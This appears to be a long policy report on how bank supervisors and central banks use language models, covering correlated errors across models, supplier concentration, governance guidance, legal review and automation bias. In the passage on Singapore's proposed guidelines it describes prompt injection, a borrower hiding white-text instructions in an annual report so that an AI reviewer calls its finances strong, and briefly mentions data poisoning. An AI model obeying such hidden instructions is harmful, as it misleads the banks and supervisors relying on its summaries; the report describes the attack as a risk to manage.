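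Models from the same company made more similar mistakes than models from different companies, but the difference was small, at 2 percentage points on the first set of questions and 7 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first set, where pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since good models will agree with each other when the official answer is wrong. If the pattern is real, though, institutions that each choose the best model available will make increasingly similar errors.

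A newer test is closer to a supervisor's work because it concerns the law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

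The models do not always fail together. For 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On only seven of those did at least 36 models choose the same wrong answer. People also share misconceptions, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which different models' answers resembled one another much more than different people's did, and Hansen and Lee cite market experiments in which models' answers varied less than people's.

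### When the supervisor and the bank use the same model

A supervisor's review is useful only if it catches problems that the bank missed. Suppose that the bank and the supervisor each use a language model to check documents, and each misses a share m of the real problems. If r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

In a hypothetical case where a bank and its supervisor each miss 10% of problems, 1% get past both if their misses are independent. The share rises to 6.4% if the misses have a correlation of 0.6. If both use the same model in the same way, it is 10%, and the second check adds nothing. The bank's and the supervisor's reports would look equally thorough in all three cases.

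A clause in the Credit Suisse prospectus made a write-off depend on capital adequacy. If a bank's lawyers had used a model that overlooked such a condition, and the supervisor had then used the same model and also found no problem, the second result would have looked like independent confirmation. The model could also approve text that it might have written itself. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade other models' answers overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. A supervisor that uses a model to assess a bank's model-written risk report could overrate the report for the same reason.

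Different authorities can also make the same error. Four of those whose experiments appear above (the HKMA, the Bundesbank, the Bank of Italy and ASIC) used some version of Meta's Llama, though for different tasks. Even different versions of a model can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 and 3.2, two closely related models, were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. If several authorities used the BIS's prompt with the same model, they could all miss a clause that law firms copy from one prospectus to the next, and none could alert the others, as an authority that found it normally would.

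Shared false alarms could be even more harmful. If a common tool wrongly rates a type of bond as risky, supervisors in several countries might press their banks to sell it in the same month. The selling would push down the price, which would seem to confirm the warning.

### A small group of suppliers

Institutions that use different models may still depend on the same few companies. In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers increases operational risk for both private firms and public authorities. The review includes Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the study found that firms can share a risk even if they use AI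 for different tasks, because they depend on the same model and cloud companies.

Europe had already experienced such a risk when a US export-control directive in June 2026 led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access, according to ECB president Christine Lagarde's speech *Where AI risks meet* (2026). European users abruptly lost both models. One returned weeks later, and the other remained available only to organisations vetted by the US government, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The suspension hit many institutions at once, as herding and correlated error can, though it was a different problem. Rules on outside suppliers can require each firm to have a backup, but if every firm plans to switch to the same second supplier, that supplier may not have enough capacity.

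Authorities know little about how concentrated this dependence is. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, used AI suppliers as a case study in its report *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025). The case study examined how critical the suppliers are, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace them, according to the FSB's announcement (2025). According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the report describes dependence on suppliers and market correlations as particularly difficult to monitor, partly because data are scarce.

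### What officials think

Most official statements take seriously the possibility that AI users will behave alike. The FSB advises authorities to watch for reliance on common data or pre-trained models that could cause herd behaviour, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. Hansen and Lee note that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the concern in 2025 that a concentrated AI market could make trading more correlated. The European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers warned that firms with similar models could react alike to a shock and reinforce price movements. Cornelia Holthausen, an ECB official, went further in a November 2026 article that Central Banking headlined *AI may be going too far, too fast*.

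Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, extend the warning to the authorities. They expect AI to spread within these institutions "by stealth" and take over increasingly high-level work because it is cheap and performs well, even if the authorities prefer to be cautious. They also note that financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so a model has little to learn from. Models that agree in normal times may therefore have no sound basis for agreeing in a crisis.

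Mainly researchers argue that the danger is overstated, and no major central bank appears to have officially adopted this view. Hansen and Lee argue that wider use of AI could mean fewer price bubbles. In their simulations, models that were not advised to herd moved prices to the true value faster than people did. Liu, who discussed the paper at a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas conference, stressed that both steps in the usual warning are uncertain. AI might increase or reduce herding, and herding might make markets less stable or help them absorb information faster.

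Only 5% of asset managers in a survey cited by Lagarde had given AI even partly autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, which is also a reason for calm. But this figure excludes managers who read a model's summary and then decide for themselves, and people who rely on the same faulty summary can still make the same mistake. Hansen and Lee cite a study of ChatGPT outages, which found that investors already used it enough to affect trading and market outcomes.

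Hansen and Lee tested whether models copy other traders, while most of the official warnings concern similar models, common data and shared suppliers, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. The results are a good reason to worry less about copying, at least with models from 2024 and early 2025, but they provide no evidence that correlated error is rare.

### Diversity, private data and stress tests

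Kim and colleagues' figures suggest that adding a model from a different company helps only a little, and it can make results worse. Suppose that the best model has a typical error of 1 and the second-best 1.2. If the correlation between their errors is 0.6, averaging the two reduces the error variance by just 3% compared with using the best model alone. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging raises the variance by 15%, and the institution would do better to use only the best model. The institution also has to test and approve a second model and maintain its prompts.

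A second model is more useful for finding cases that a person should read. The Colombian vote failed because the majority overruled the models that had the right answer. If staff had examined the questions on which the models disagreed, they might have found that answer. This takes staff time, since 15 models will disagree often, and nobody would look at the questions that all of them got wrong in the same way.

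Methods that do not use language models probably offer more diversity. Word counts score policy statements less accurately than language models do, but in the Canadian newspaper study their scores clearly differed from the models' scores. For bank documents, supervisors could have staff read a random sample unaided. This is slow, but people are less likely to miss the same clause as the bank's software.

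Private data can help when the errors come from shared sources. If every investor reads the same news, a supervisor with loan-level data or inspection findings has information the market lacks. The supervisor has less of an advantage over the bank itself, because the bank supplies much of this data. A model can also misread private data. In the colour experiment, Claude 3.5 received its signals privately and misread all of them. A supervisor may also have to use a weaker in-house model to keep the data confidential. That model will probably miss more, but its mistakes may differ more from those of the bank's model.

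Supervisors could use a stress test to find out, before a crisis, how similarly firms' models react. They would give the same scenario to the models and prompts that firms actually use and record what each one recommends. They should look at the extremes as well as the average. For example, if 20 funds each have a 20% chance of selling €100 million of the same bonds, expected sales are €400 million whether or not the funds share a model. But suppose the market cannot absorb sales of €1 billion at once, which is what ten funds would sell. The chance that ten or more sell together is about 0.3% if they decide independently, whereas if they all follow the same model, there is a 20% chance that all of them sell.

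Such a test is hard to run, because firms would have to hand over prompts and data they regard as trade secrets, and supervisors would have to repeat it whenever a major model changed. The scenarios would also have to be new, because a model may have learned in training that markets recovered after March 2020. A simpler exercise is to switch off the main model for a week, as the US directive in effect did in June 2026, and see which tasks stop and how many institutions turn to the same replacement.

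## Who is responsible when a model informs a decision

A faulty model can mislead a dozen authorities at once, but each authority still answers for its own decisions. A bank that challenges a measure in court sues the supervisor, not the analyst who ran the prompt or the company that sold the model. Responsibility is harder to trace inside the authority, where an analyst runs the model, an inspector edits the result, a manager approves it, and the official who signs the decision may have read only a two-page summary.

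The main guidance for central banks' own use of AI is the BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025). It comes from a group of risk managers at the central banks of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. No central bank has to follow it.

### Eight kinds of risk and three lines of defence

The guidance sorts the risks into eight categories.

| Category | Examples |
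|---|---|
| Strategic | AI used without a clear plan |
| Operational | Decisions nobody can explain, untrained staff, poor data |
| Information security, privacy and cyber security | Confidential text that leaks through prompts or answers |
| Information technology | A tool for reading documents that also has permission to delete them |
| Third party | Dependence on a few suppliers |
| Model | Hallucinations, inconsistent answers, too much confidence in the output |
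| Environmental, ethical and social | Energy use, biased results |
| Reputational | Bad publicity after any of the above |

The risk categories overlap. If a model reports a breach that never happened and the supervisor puts it in a letter to the bank, the error starts as a model risk. It becomes an operational risk when nobody can explain the finding, and a reputational risk when the press hears of it. The list is more useful for deciding which departments to consult than for calculating a tool's total risk.

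Some of the BIS guidance is hard to apply as written. It rates the everyday use of bought-in AI applications as generally less risky than new AI projects, yet suggests blocking public online models for anything but risk-free activities. It also recommends using only "explicable" AI results. Taken literally, this would rule out LLMs, because nobody can fully trace how a model with billions of parameters produced a sentence. The recommendation could workably be read to mean that staff must be able to justify the result from the sources without referring to the model.

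The guidance divides responsibility using the three lines of defence, a scheme that banks and central banks already use for other risks. The first line is the staff who use AI in their work and are responsible for the risks of doing so. In a supervisory authority, that would include the inspection team. The second line, usually a risk or compliance unit, writes the rules and challenges the team's risk assessments. Internal auditors are the third line and independently check whether the first two are doing their jobs.

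Usually only the inspectors, who are the first line of defence, read the documents behind a particular finding. If they produce 400 findings a year with a model's help and the risk unit rechecks 20 at random, a wrong finding has a 5% chance of being rechecked. Auditors may later discover that inspectors have been skipping their checks, but only after the bank has received the letter containing the finding.

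### Ten actions, seen from outside

The guidance also proposes ten actions. The table shows how much an outsider could check if the central bank published the relevant document.

| Proposed action | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Set up an AI committee drawn from several fields | Its membership and mandate |
| Define principles for responsible use | The text |
| Set up an AI framework and update existing guidance | The text |
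| Keep an inventory of AI tools | The list, but not whether it is complete |
| Map the tools and the people they affect | Which uses the central bank has considered |
| Assess risks and controls in detail | A summary, but not the evidence behind it |
| Monitor the tools regularly | Error rates, and how staff measured them |
| Report anomalies and incidents | The number reported, but not the number missed |
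| Train staff | The courses, but not what staff learned |
| Review and adapt the framework | The dates and content of revisions |

Outsiders can check none of these unless the central bank publishes them. Even then, most of the documents show what the central bank intends, and only someone with access to its files, such as a national audit office, can tell whether staff comply. Error rates would be the most informative. A central bank would tell the public more by disclosing that its document tool missed 15% of known problems than by publishing ten pages of principles. The ten actions also don't include keeping the prompt and answer behind each decision, which matters a great deal in a dispute.

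Few central banks had published an AI policy by late 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that 5% of those surveyed, or about three institutions, had a public policy and 30% had one for internal use only. Another 33% were writing a policy and 32% had none. Individual departments ran about two thirds of the AI projects, while 39% of the central banks had set up a central structure to govern AI. More central banks have probably adopted policies since then.

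The reserve managers in OMFIF's 2025 study leave important decisions to people. The working group included six central banks from G20 countries, according to NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar*. One policymaker warned that a breach of reserves data would be a political problem as well as an operational one. A participant from an institution with fewer resources said, "We lag, but we cannot lag forever." In OMFIF's wider survey, 61% of central banks said AI did not yet meaningfully support their operations, so most had hardly had to test the rule that people decide. The rule is also simpler for reserve managers than for supervisors, because a central bank does not have to explain to an issuer why it sold a bond.

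In November 2026, supervisors said that authorities have to balance agility with strong data and governance structures, according to Central Banking's *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (2026). Without that governance, a tool that staff are only trying out can become part of a decision before anyone has approved it for that purpose. For example, an inspector might try a chatbot on one set of board minutes and find it helpful, and six months later the whole team might rely on it.

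### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Courts review individual decisions, however well an authority has organised its use of AI. The ECB directly supervises more than 100 of the euro area's largest banks. Under the 2013 regulation that gave it this task, it must normally let a bank comment before taking a supervisory decision, and it may rely only on objections the bank could respond to. In an emergency it can act first and hear the bank afterwards. It must also give its reasons, including the main facts and the legal grounds.

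The closest US equivalent, the procedure for a cease-and-desist order, is more like a trial. A federal banking agency uses such an order to make a bank stop or correct an unsafe practice.

| | ECB supervisory decision | US cease-and-desist order, if contested |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The bank comments on a draft, normally within two weeks | An administrative law judge holds a hearing, normally 30–60 days after the agency serves its charges |
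| Reasons | Main facts and legal grounds | Findings of fact in the agency's final decision |
| Internal review | The bank can ask the Administrative Board of Review for an opinion within one month | The head or board of the agency decides after the judge's recommendation |
| Court | The EU's General Court, within two months | A federal court of appeals, within 30 days |

The ECB's Administrative Board of Review can examine the procedure and substance of a decision, but its opinion does not bind the ECB. A bank can go to court with or without asking for this opinion.

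Most US supervisory criticism never becomes a formal order. Instead, examiners give the bank's management a list of problems to fix, or lower the bank's rating. The bank can appeal the more important of these judgments within the agency, to an official who does not report to the one who made them. But many banks would rather comply than argue with their supervisor, so a model's mistake is probably most likely to survive in these informal judgments.

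Courts enforce the duty to give reasons. In 2020 the General Court annulled fines totalling €4.8 million that the ECB had imposed on Crédit Agricole and two of its subsidiaries. The court upheld the findings that the banks had broken the rules, but found that the ECB had not adequately explained how it set the amounts. A fine based on a model's severity score of 7 out of 10 would have the same problem unless the authority could explain what a 7 means and why the case is not a 5.

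Legislators wrote neither set of rules with LLMs in mind, and whether the authority must also disclose that it used a model probably depends on what the model contributed. If an inspector learns of a problem from a model and the bank's own documents confirm it, the decision can rest on those documents, much as it could if the inspector had learned of the problem from an anonymous letter. The situation is different when the model's output is itself the evidence. For example, some tools under development in 2025 were meant to estimate how far one director dominates a board's discussions. The minutes contain no such estimate, so an authority that relied on it would have to defend the prompt, the scale and the model's accuracy.

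### One finding, from flag to measure

Suppose a supervisor uses a model to review two years of a bank's board minutes. According to the model's output, the bank exceeded its own limit on commercial property loans for three quarters and the board never discussed the breach. The supervisor eventually orders the bank to make no new property loans until it is back within the limit.

| Stage | Who must explain | What they must explain | Records needed |
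|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Analyst | Which documents and instructions the model received | Prompt, documents, model version and settings, the answer from every run |
| Finding | Inspector | Which pages support the finding | Page references, edits to the model's text |
| Draft measure | Supervisory and legal staff | Which rule applies, and why a milder measure would not be enough | Successive drafts, legal analysis |
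| Hearing | Inspector | How the authority dealt with each of the bank's objections | The bank's reply, the assessment of each point |
| Decision | Officials who approve it | The facts and reasons in the decision | The papers they received, including any model-written summary |
| Review | The authority's lawyers | Why the reasons given at the time were sufficient | All of the above |

No quotation can prove that the board never discussed the limit, so the inspector has to read the minutes for all three quarters. Suppose the May minutes refer to a paper in an annex that records such a discussion. If the analyst didn't upload the annex, the model could not have used it. With the list of documents supplied, the inspector could quickly find the cause. Without that list, staff might blame the model and make the same mistake with the next one.

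The prompt matters for similar reasons. "List the board's failures" presupposes that there were some, whereas "For each quarter, quote any discussion of the limit, or write 'none found'" allows for either result. A reviewer who sees only the finished letter cannot tell which prompt produced it. The reviewer also needs the answers from every run, because an analyst who ran the prompt five times may have kept the one answer that reported a failure.

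At the hearing, the bank sends an 80-page reply with the minutes of an extra board meeting attached. If busy staff have a model summarise the reply and the summary omits the minutes, the bank has been heard only as a formality. The authority's decision would then rest on incomplete facts, and the bank would have good grounds to challenge it.

The officials who approve the measure need to know which pages show the excess and why the bank's explanation failed to convince the inspectors, but they don't need to understand how the model works. If their briefing is itself a model's summary of the file, they should also have the bank's reply.

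Running the prompt again is a poor substitute for keeping records, because the answer may differ and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Asking the model a year later why it flagged the loans would produce new text, which may not describe what happened the first time. That explanation would also come too late, because US courts judge an agency's order on the reasons the agency gave when it made the order, and EU courts generally do not accept an explanation first given during the lawsuit.

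Even if an authority logs its use of a model, the bank may not see the logs. The ECB can withhold internal documents when a bank asks for access to its file, and US agencies can claim a privilege for their examiners' opinions and recommendations. An authority might argue that a prompt is part of its internal deliberations. The logs would then mainly help the authority's own reviewers and auditors, and any court that ordered the authority to produce them.

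Banks face similar demands for records from their supervisors. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has a framework for examiners assessing banks' use of AI that includes a chapter on documentation and auditability. A bank could reasonably ask whether its supervisor meets the same standard.

None of these stages would have taken place if the model had missed the excess. The rights to a hearing, reasons and an appeal protect banks against undeserved measures, but they do little for depositors when a supervisor misses a problem, because there is no decision to appeal. Investigators would want to see the model's prompts and outputs after a bank failure, so an authority should also keep records of runs in which the model found nothing.

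### How well people check a model's work

The BIS guidance tells central banks to treat a model's output as a draft and have an expert review it closely, because wrong output can look accurate. Most official statements treat human review as the main safeguard, but experiments with professionals suggest that it is weaker than it sounds.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants business problems to solve with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. They designed one problem so that the spreadsheet alone suggested the wrong answer, and consultants had to notice details in interview notes to find the right one. About 84% of the consultants who worked without the model got it right, compared with 70% of those given the model and 60% of those given both the model and a short training on how to use it. Graders still rated recommendations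 written with the model higher for quality, even when the recommendations were wrong. Combining figures with remarks from interviews is a large part of a bank inspection, so this result should especially worry supervisors.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a smaller trial of doctors with longer training. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. One group received the model's ordinary advice and scored 85%. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. The trial had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

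Experienced people are less likely to follow a wrong AI suggestion, but they still often do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80% to 20%. This study did not involve an LLM, and none of the three studies tested bank supervisors, who usually have more time than a radiologist and can ask a colleague.

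Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but that can make reviewers less careful. Suppose a model drafts 200 findings a year, of which 20 are wrong, and an alert reviewer catches 18 of them. Two wrong findings reach the banks. A better model produces only 4 wrong findings, but the reviewer has grown used to good drafts and catches just one. Three wrong findings then reach the banks, even though the model made a fifth as many mistakes.

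Some regulators doubt that a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system does, is the right test. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability. Overall accountability has the advantage of falling on someone senior enough to pay for testing or withdraw a tool, but it doesn't find errors. A director who is accountable for 200 findings and has read none of them needs someone else to measure how many are wrong.

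In its final guidance for financial firms, published in October 2026, the FSB asks firms to specify when an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks by itself) must have a person's approval before it continues, according to 金融界's *全球金融监管标准制定机构呼吁：银行、企业要加强对AI智能体的人工监管* (2026). The Cambridge survey report of 2026, by contrast, argues that regulators must themselves adopt agents that can act without human oversight, to match the systems they oversee, as The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reported. Speed is a fair argument for using such agents to watch payments for fraud, but a poor one for using them in a formal measure, because the bank has two weeks to comment anyway.

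### Making review more than a signature

One remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the model's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested versions of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with online volunteers who received advice about healthy meals from a simulated AI system. Making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than showing them explanations did. The designs that helped most were also the ones participants liked least. An authority that chooses its tools by staff satisfaction may therefore choose ones that weaken review.

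A reviewer also needs the source documents, enough time to read them and the freedom to reject a draft without having to justify the delay. A reviewer who checks sixty flags in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to compare two short passages but not to search a year of meeting minutes for a missing discussion.

The share of drafts that reviewers approve says little by itself. An approval rate of 99% could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is reading. To tell the difference, an authority can plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers catch, removing the rest before anything leaves the building. If they catch 14 of 20, the catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about

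1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.20

so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Narrowing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 80 planted errors. The errors must also resemble real ones. A capital ratio of 900% tests whether the reviewer is awake, while a dropped condition in a contract clause tests whether the reviewer compares the draft with the source.

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers start from the same model-written draft, because they will tend to miss the same errors, just as a bank and a supervisor using the same model would. Giving the second reviewer the source documents without the model's text would make the two checks more independent, but the reviewer would have to repeat part of the work.

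### Confidential files and outside suppliers

Supervisors are bound by professional secrecy. EU banking law lets them disclose confidential information about a bank only in summary or aggregate form, with some exceptions, such as criminal cases and exchanges between authorities. In the United States, confidential supervisory information remains the property of the agency even when the bank holds a copy. Sending such information to a model on an outside company's servers therefore raises legal as well as technical questions.

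The BIS guidance suggests finding out whether a supplier stores prompts, uses them to improve its model or shares them with other companies, and who owns the prompts and answers. It also advises checking the terms regularly, because the supplier can change them without notice. A contract can make the supplier pay for a leak, but the authority still has to explain to the bank how the bank's files got out.

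Information can also leak inside the authority. If a regulatory chatbot searches every supervisory file, an inspector working on one bank could ask for examples of weak lending controls and get an answer drawn from a competing bank's file that the inspector has no right to see. The search tool has to apply each file's access rights.

Training a model on confidential files causes a longer-lasting problem, because the model may later reproduce parts of them. The guidance recommends classifying each model by the most sensitive data it was trained on. A model trained on board minutes would then be as confidential as the minutes, and the authority could not share it freely with other supervisors. Retrieval avoids this, since the documents stay outside the model and staff can delete them.

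Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Implementation and governance of artificial intelligence in central banks* that central banks prefer their own private computing centres to outside cloud services and use both open and closed models. Software developed in-house fits the work better but can require a large investment. Bought software is quicker to set up and easier to maintain, but it makes the central bank more dependent on the supplier. Keeping a model in-house also lets the authority preserve the exact version it used, which is an advantage when a court may review the decision.

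Supervisors often use the same model supplier as the banks they oversee. The Star reported that 69% of all respondents in the Cambridge survey relied on OpenAI, as did 76% of those from the industry. A supervisor that depends on a company for its daily work may be less willing to tell banks that they rely on that company too much. The company also gets a record of what the supervisor asks about, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevent this.

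Keeping the records needed to review a decision makes confidentiality harder to protect. A log of prompts contains every passage staff pasted into them, so it duplicates the most sensitive parts of the file. The authority has to protect the log as well as the original and set a date for deleting it. That date should fall after the appeal period ends, and probably much later for large banks, because problems the model missed may take years to appear.

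### What to tell the public

The BIS guidance recommends disclosing the use of AI and labelling work that involves it. A label helps readers of a research paper or a translated speech decide how closely to check it. It is less useful on a letter to a bank, because the bank cannot tell from "Prepared with the assistance of AI" whether a model corrected the spelling or found the breach. Staff may also come to treat the label as an excuse. The bank would learn more from a sentence stating that an inspector had checked each finding against the documents listed.

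If an authority publishes the exact prompt it uses to screen recovery plans, banks can tailor their drafts to it, as they could with the HKMA's published prompt. A bank might use the prompt to fix a real omission before submitting its plan, but it could also learn which phrases hide a weakness. An authority can avoid most of this risk by publishing what each tool does, which decisions it informs, how staff tested it and how often it was wrong, and by giving the prompts and test documents only to auditors.

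## What authorities require of the firms they supervise: Singapore and the United States

Supervisors have written far more about how banks should manage AI than about how they manage AI themselves. In 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and the supervisor of its whole financial sector, put every kind of AI under one set of guidelines. The US banking agencies rewrote their guidance on financial models that year but left out generative AI, and one of them later gave its examiners a separate framework for it.

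To see how the two countries' requirements differ, suppose a bank operates in both and uses an outside company's LLM to read its loan files and draft a one-page summary of each large borrower. A credit officer edits and signs each summary, and the bank sends the summaries to its supervisor every quarter. If the LLM omits that an office building's main tenant is leaving, the supervisor may mistake a risky loan for a sound one.

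### Singapore: one text for every kind of AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*), including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). They therefore cover both a bank's drafting tool and a chatbot at a fund manager with ten employees.

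Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists MAS's four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountabilities, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from other companies, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for oversight, and they set the firm's risk appetite (how much risk it is willing to accept), policies and procedures. In the example, the board might decide that the bank may use a model for documents that go to a supervisor only if the officer who signs them has also read the loan file. The board would not read the summaries itself.

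Under MAS's proposal of November 2025, firms would identify where they use AI, keep an up-to-date inventory, and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Finding the uses may be the hardest part, because an LLM can be added as a feature of software the firm already has, such as a word processor, without the budget and owner that a credit-scoring model has.

The rating can also go out of date while the software stays the same. If officers who once read every loan file come to rely on the draft alone, the tool should have a higher rating, but no one has made a change that would prompt a new rating.

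The proposal's controls over an AI system's life cycle cover data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and changes to the system. The proposal also names dangers particular to generative AI, including prompt injection and data poisoning, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. For example, a borrower could add a line in white type at the end of its annual report telling any AI system to describe the borrower's finances as strong, and the bank's tool might do so. Data poisoning means planting false material in a model's training data.

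The most visible change since the consultation is the timetable. The proposal gave firms 12 months to meet all the expectations. Under the final guidelines, firms should meet those on oversight and risk management systems (Sections 3 and 4) from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capabilities (Sections 5 and 6) by 7 October 2028. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters had predicted that the proposal's detailed controls would require major compliance work, which may be why MAS allowed more time.

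The order makes sense, since a bank has to know which tools it has before it can decide how to control them. But in the two years before the testing expectations apply, the bank will probably replace its model at least once, and its supervisor will read eight quarters of summaries.

To help firms work out the details, MAS published a toolkit for managing AI risk in March 2026, with a handbook and case studies. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped to write it. The handbook gives practical guidance on traditional, generative and agentic AI, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). It should save smaller firms work. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms need for AI agents.

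In Singapore, MAS guidelines are not legally binding, unlike MAS notices. A firm that ignores the guidelines commits no offence and pays no fine, but MAS may take this into account when it assesses how risky the firm is. That assessment affects how closely MAS supervises the firm, so few banks will treat the guidelines as optional.

### The April revision in the United States

From 2011, US banks managed their models under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new letter also replaced a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

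The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A model's inherent risk depends on factors such as its complexity, assumptions and data quality. Its materiality depends on how much of the bank's business its output affects and what the output is used for. A complicated model for a tiny portfolio may need little more than occasional monitoring. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier than others.

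To validate a model, staff examine whether its design makes sense, compare its output with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The bank also needs what the agencies call "effective challenge", criticism from subject experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

These ideas come from the 2011 letter, but the new text is less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It lets each bank decide how often to review its models, whereas the 2011 letter called for a review of each model at least once a year. It also drops the board of directors' explicit duties. The agencies now state that failing to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they can still act if poor model management results in a violation of law or an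 unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 does not cover LLMs, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that such tools are not exempt from supervision, since the general expectations of banks still apply. It also notes that the agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out most of the problems themselves. Both are right, because the bank in the example still has to control its drafting tool but SR 26-2 sets no standard for doing so.

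The exclusion is defensible. Comparing output with outcomes works well for a model that predicts a 2% default rate, because the bank can later count the defaults. A page of text about a borrower has no such outcome, so someone has to read the loan file and decide what the page should have contained.

The exclusion also oddly separates models that do the same job. A bank might score the tone of policy statements with a small BERT classifier, like those the BIS trained, which assigns labels but writes no text. The guidance covers this classifier if its scores count as quantitative estimates. If the bank then switches to a Llama model for the same job, as the Bundesbank did in MILA, the guidance no longer applies, even though the larger model is harder to examine and its answers can vary from run to run. Mixed systems are harder to classify. If an LLM's score is one of the inputs to an ordinary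 equation for predicting defaults, the equation remains in scope, and anyone who validates it has to assess the quality of that input.

### What the Comptroller means by super intelligence

More than six months later, the OCC filled part of the gap for the national banks it supervises. On 4 November 2026, it issued a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "super intelligence" in ordinary business (OCC, *Super Intelligence*, 2026).

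AI researchers usually use "super intelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The OCC uses it for everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. The wording follows an executive order published in October 2026. This definition includes even a ten-year-old program that scores credit card applications. In practice, the framework mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 covers the rest.

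The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The right-hand column of the table applies each pillar to the invented bank.

| Pillar | What an examiner considers | The drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may draft summaries but not send them |
| Risk | What happens if its output is unfit for use | The supervisor misjudges a borrower |
| Control | What prevents wrong or unsafe actions | It can read loan files but not change them |
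| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | The credit officer and a named executive |
| Resilience | How the bank copes when it fails | Officers can write the summaries themselves |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls work | Test results, logs and audit reports |

The main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences grow. Examiners are to judge a system by those consequences, how much it may do on its own and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based program that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. The OCC also illustrates the principle with a method for sorting systems into risk tiers, but banks do not have to adopt that method.

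The drafting tool resembles the OCC's low-risk example because it cannot act on its own and a person signs every page. But its drafts leave the bank, and the supervisor relies on them. If SR 26-2's reasoning about purpose applied to LLMs, it would also count against a low rating, because the summaries serve a regulatory requirement. A bank that put the tool in its lowest tier as "drafting assistance" would be considering what the software does but overlooking the supervisor's reliance on its drafts.

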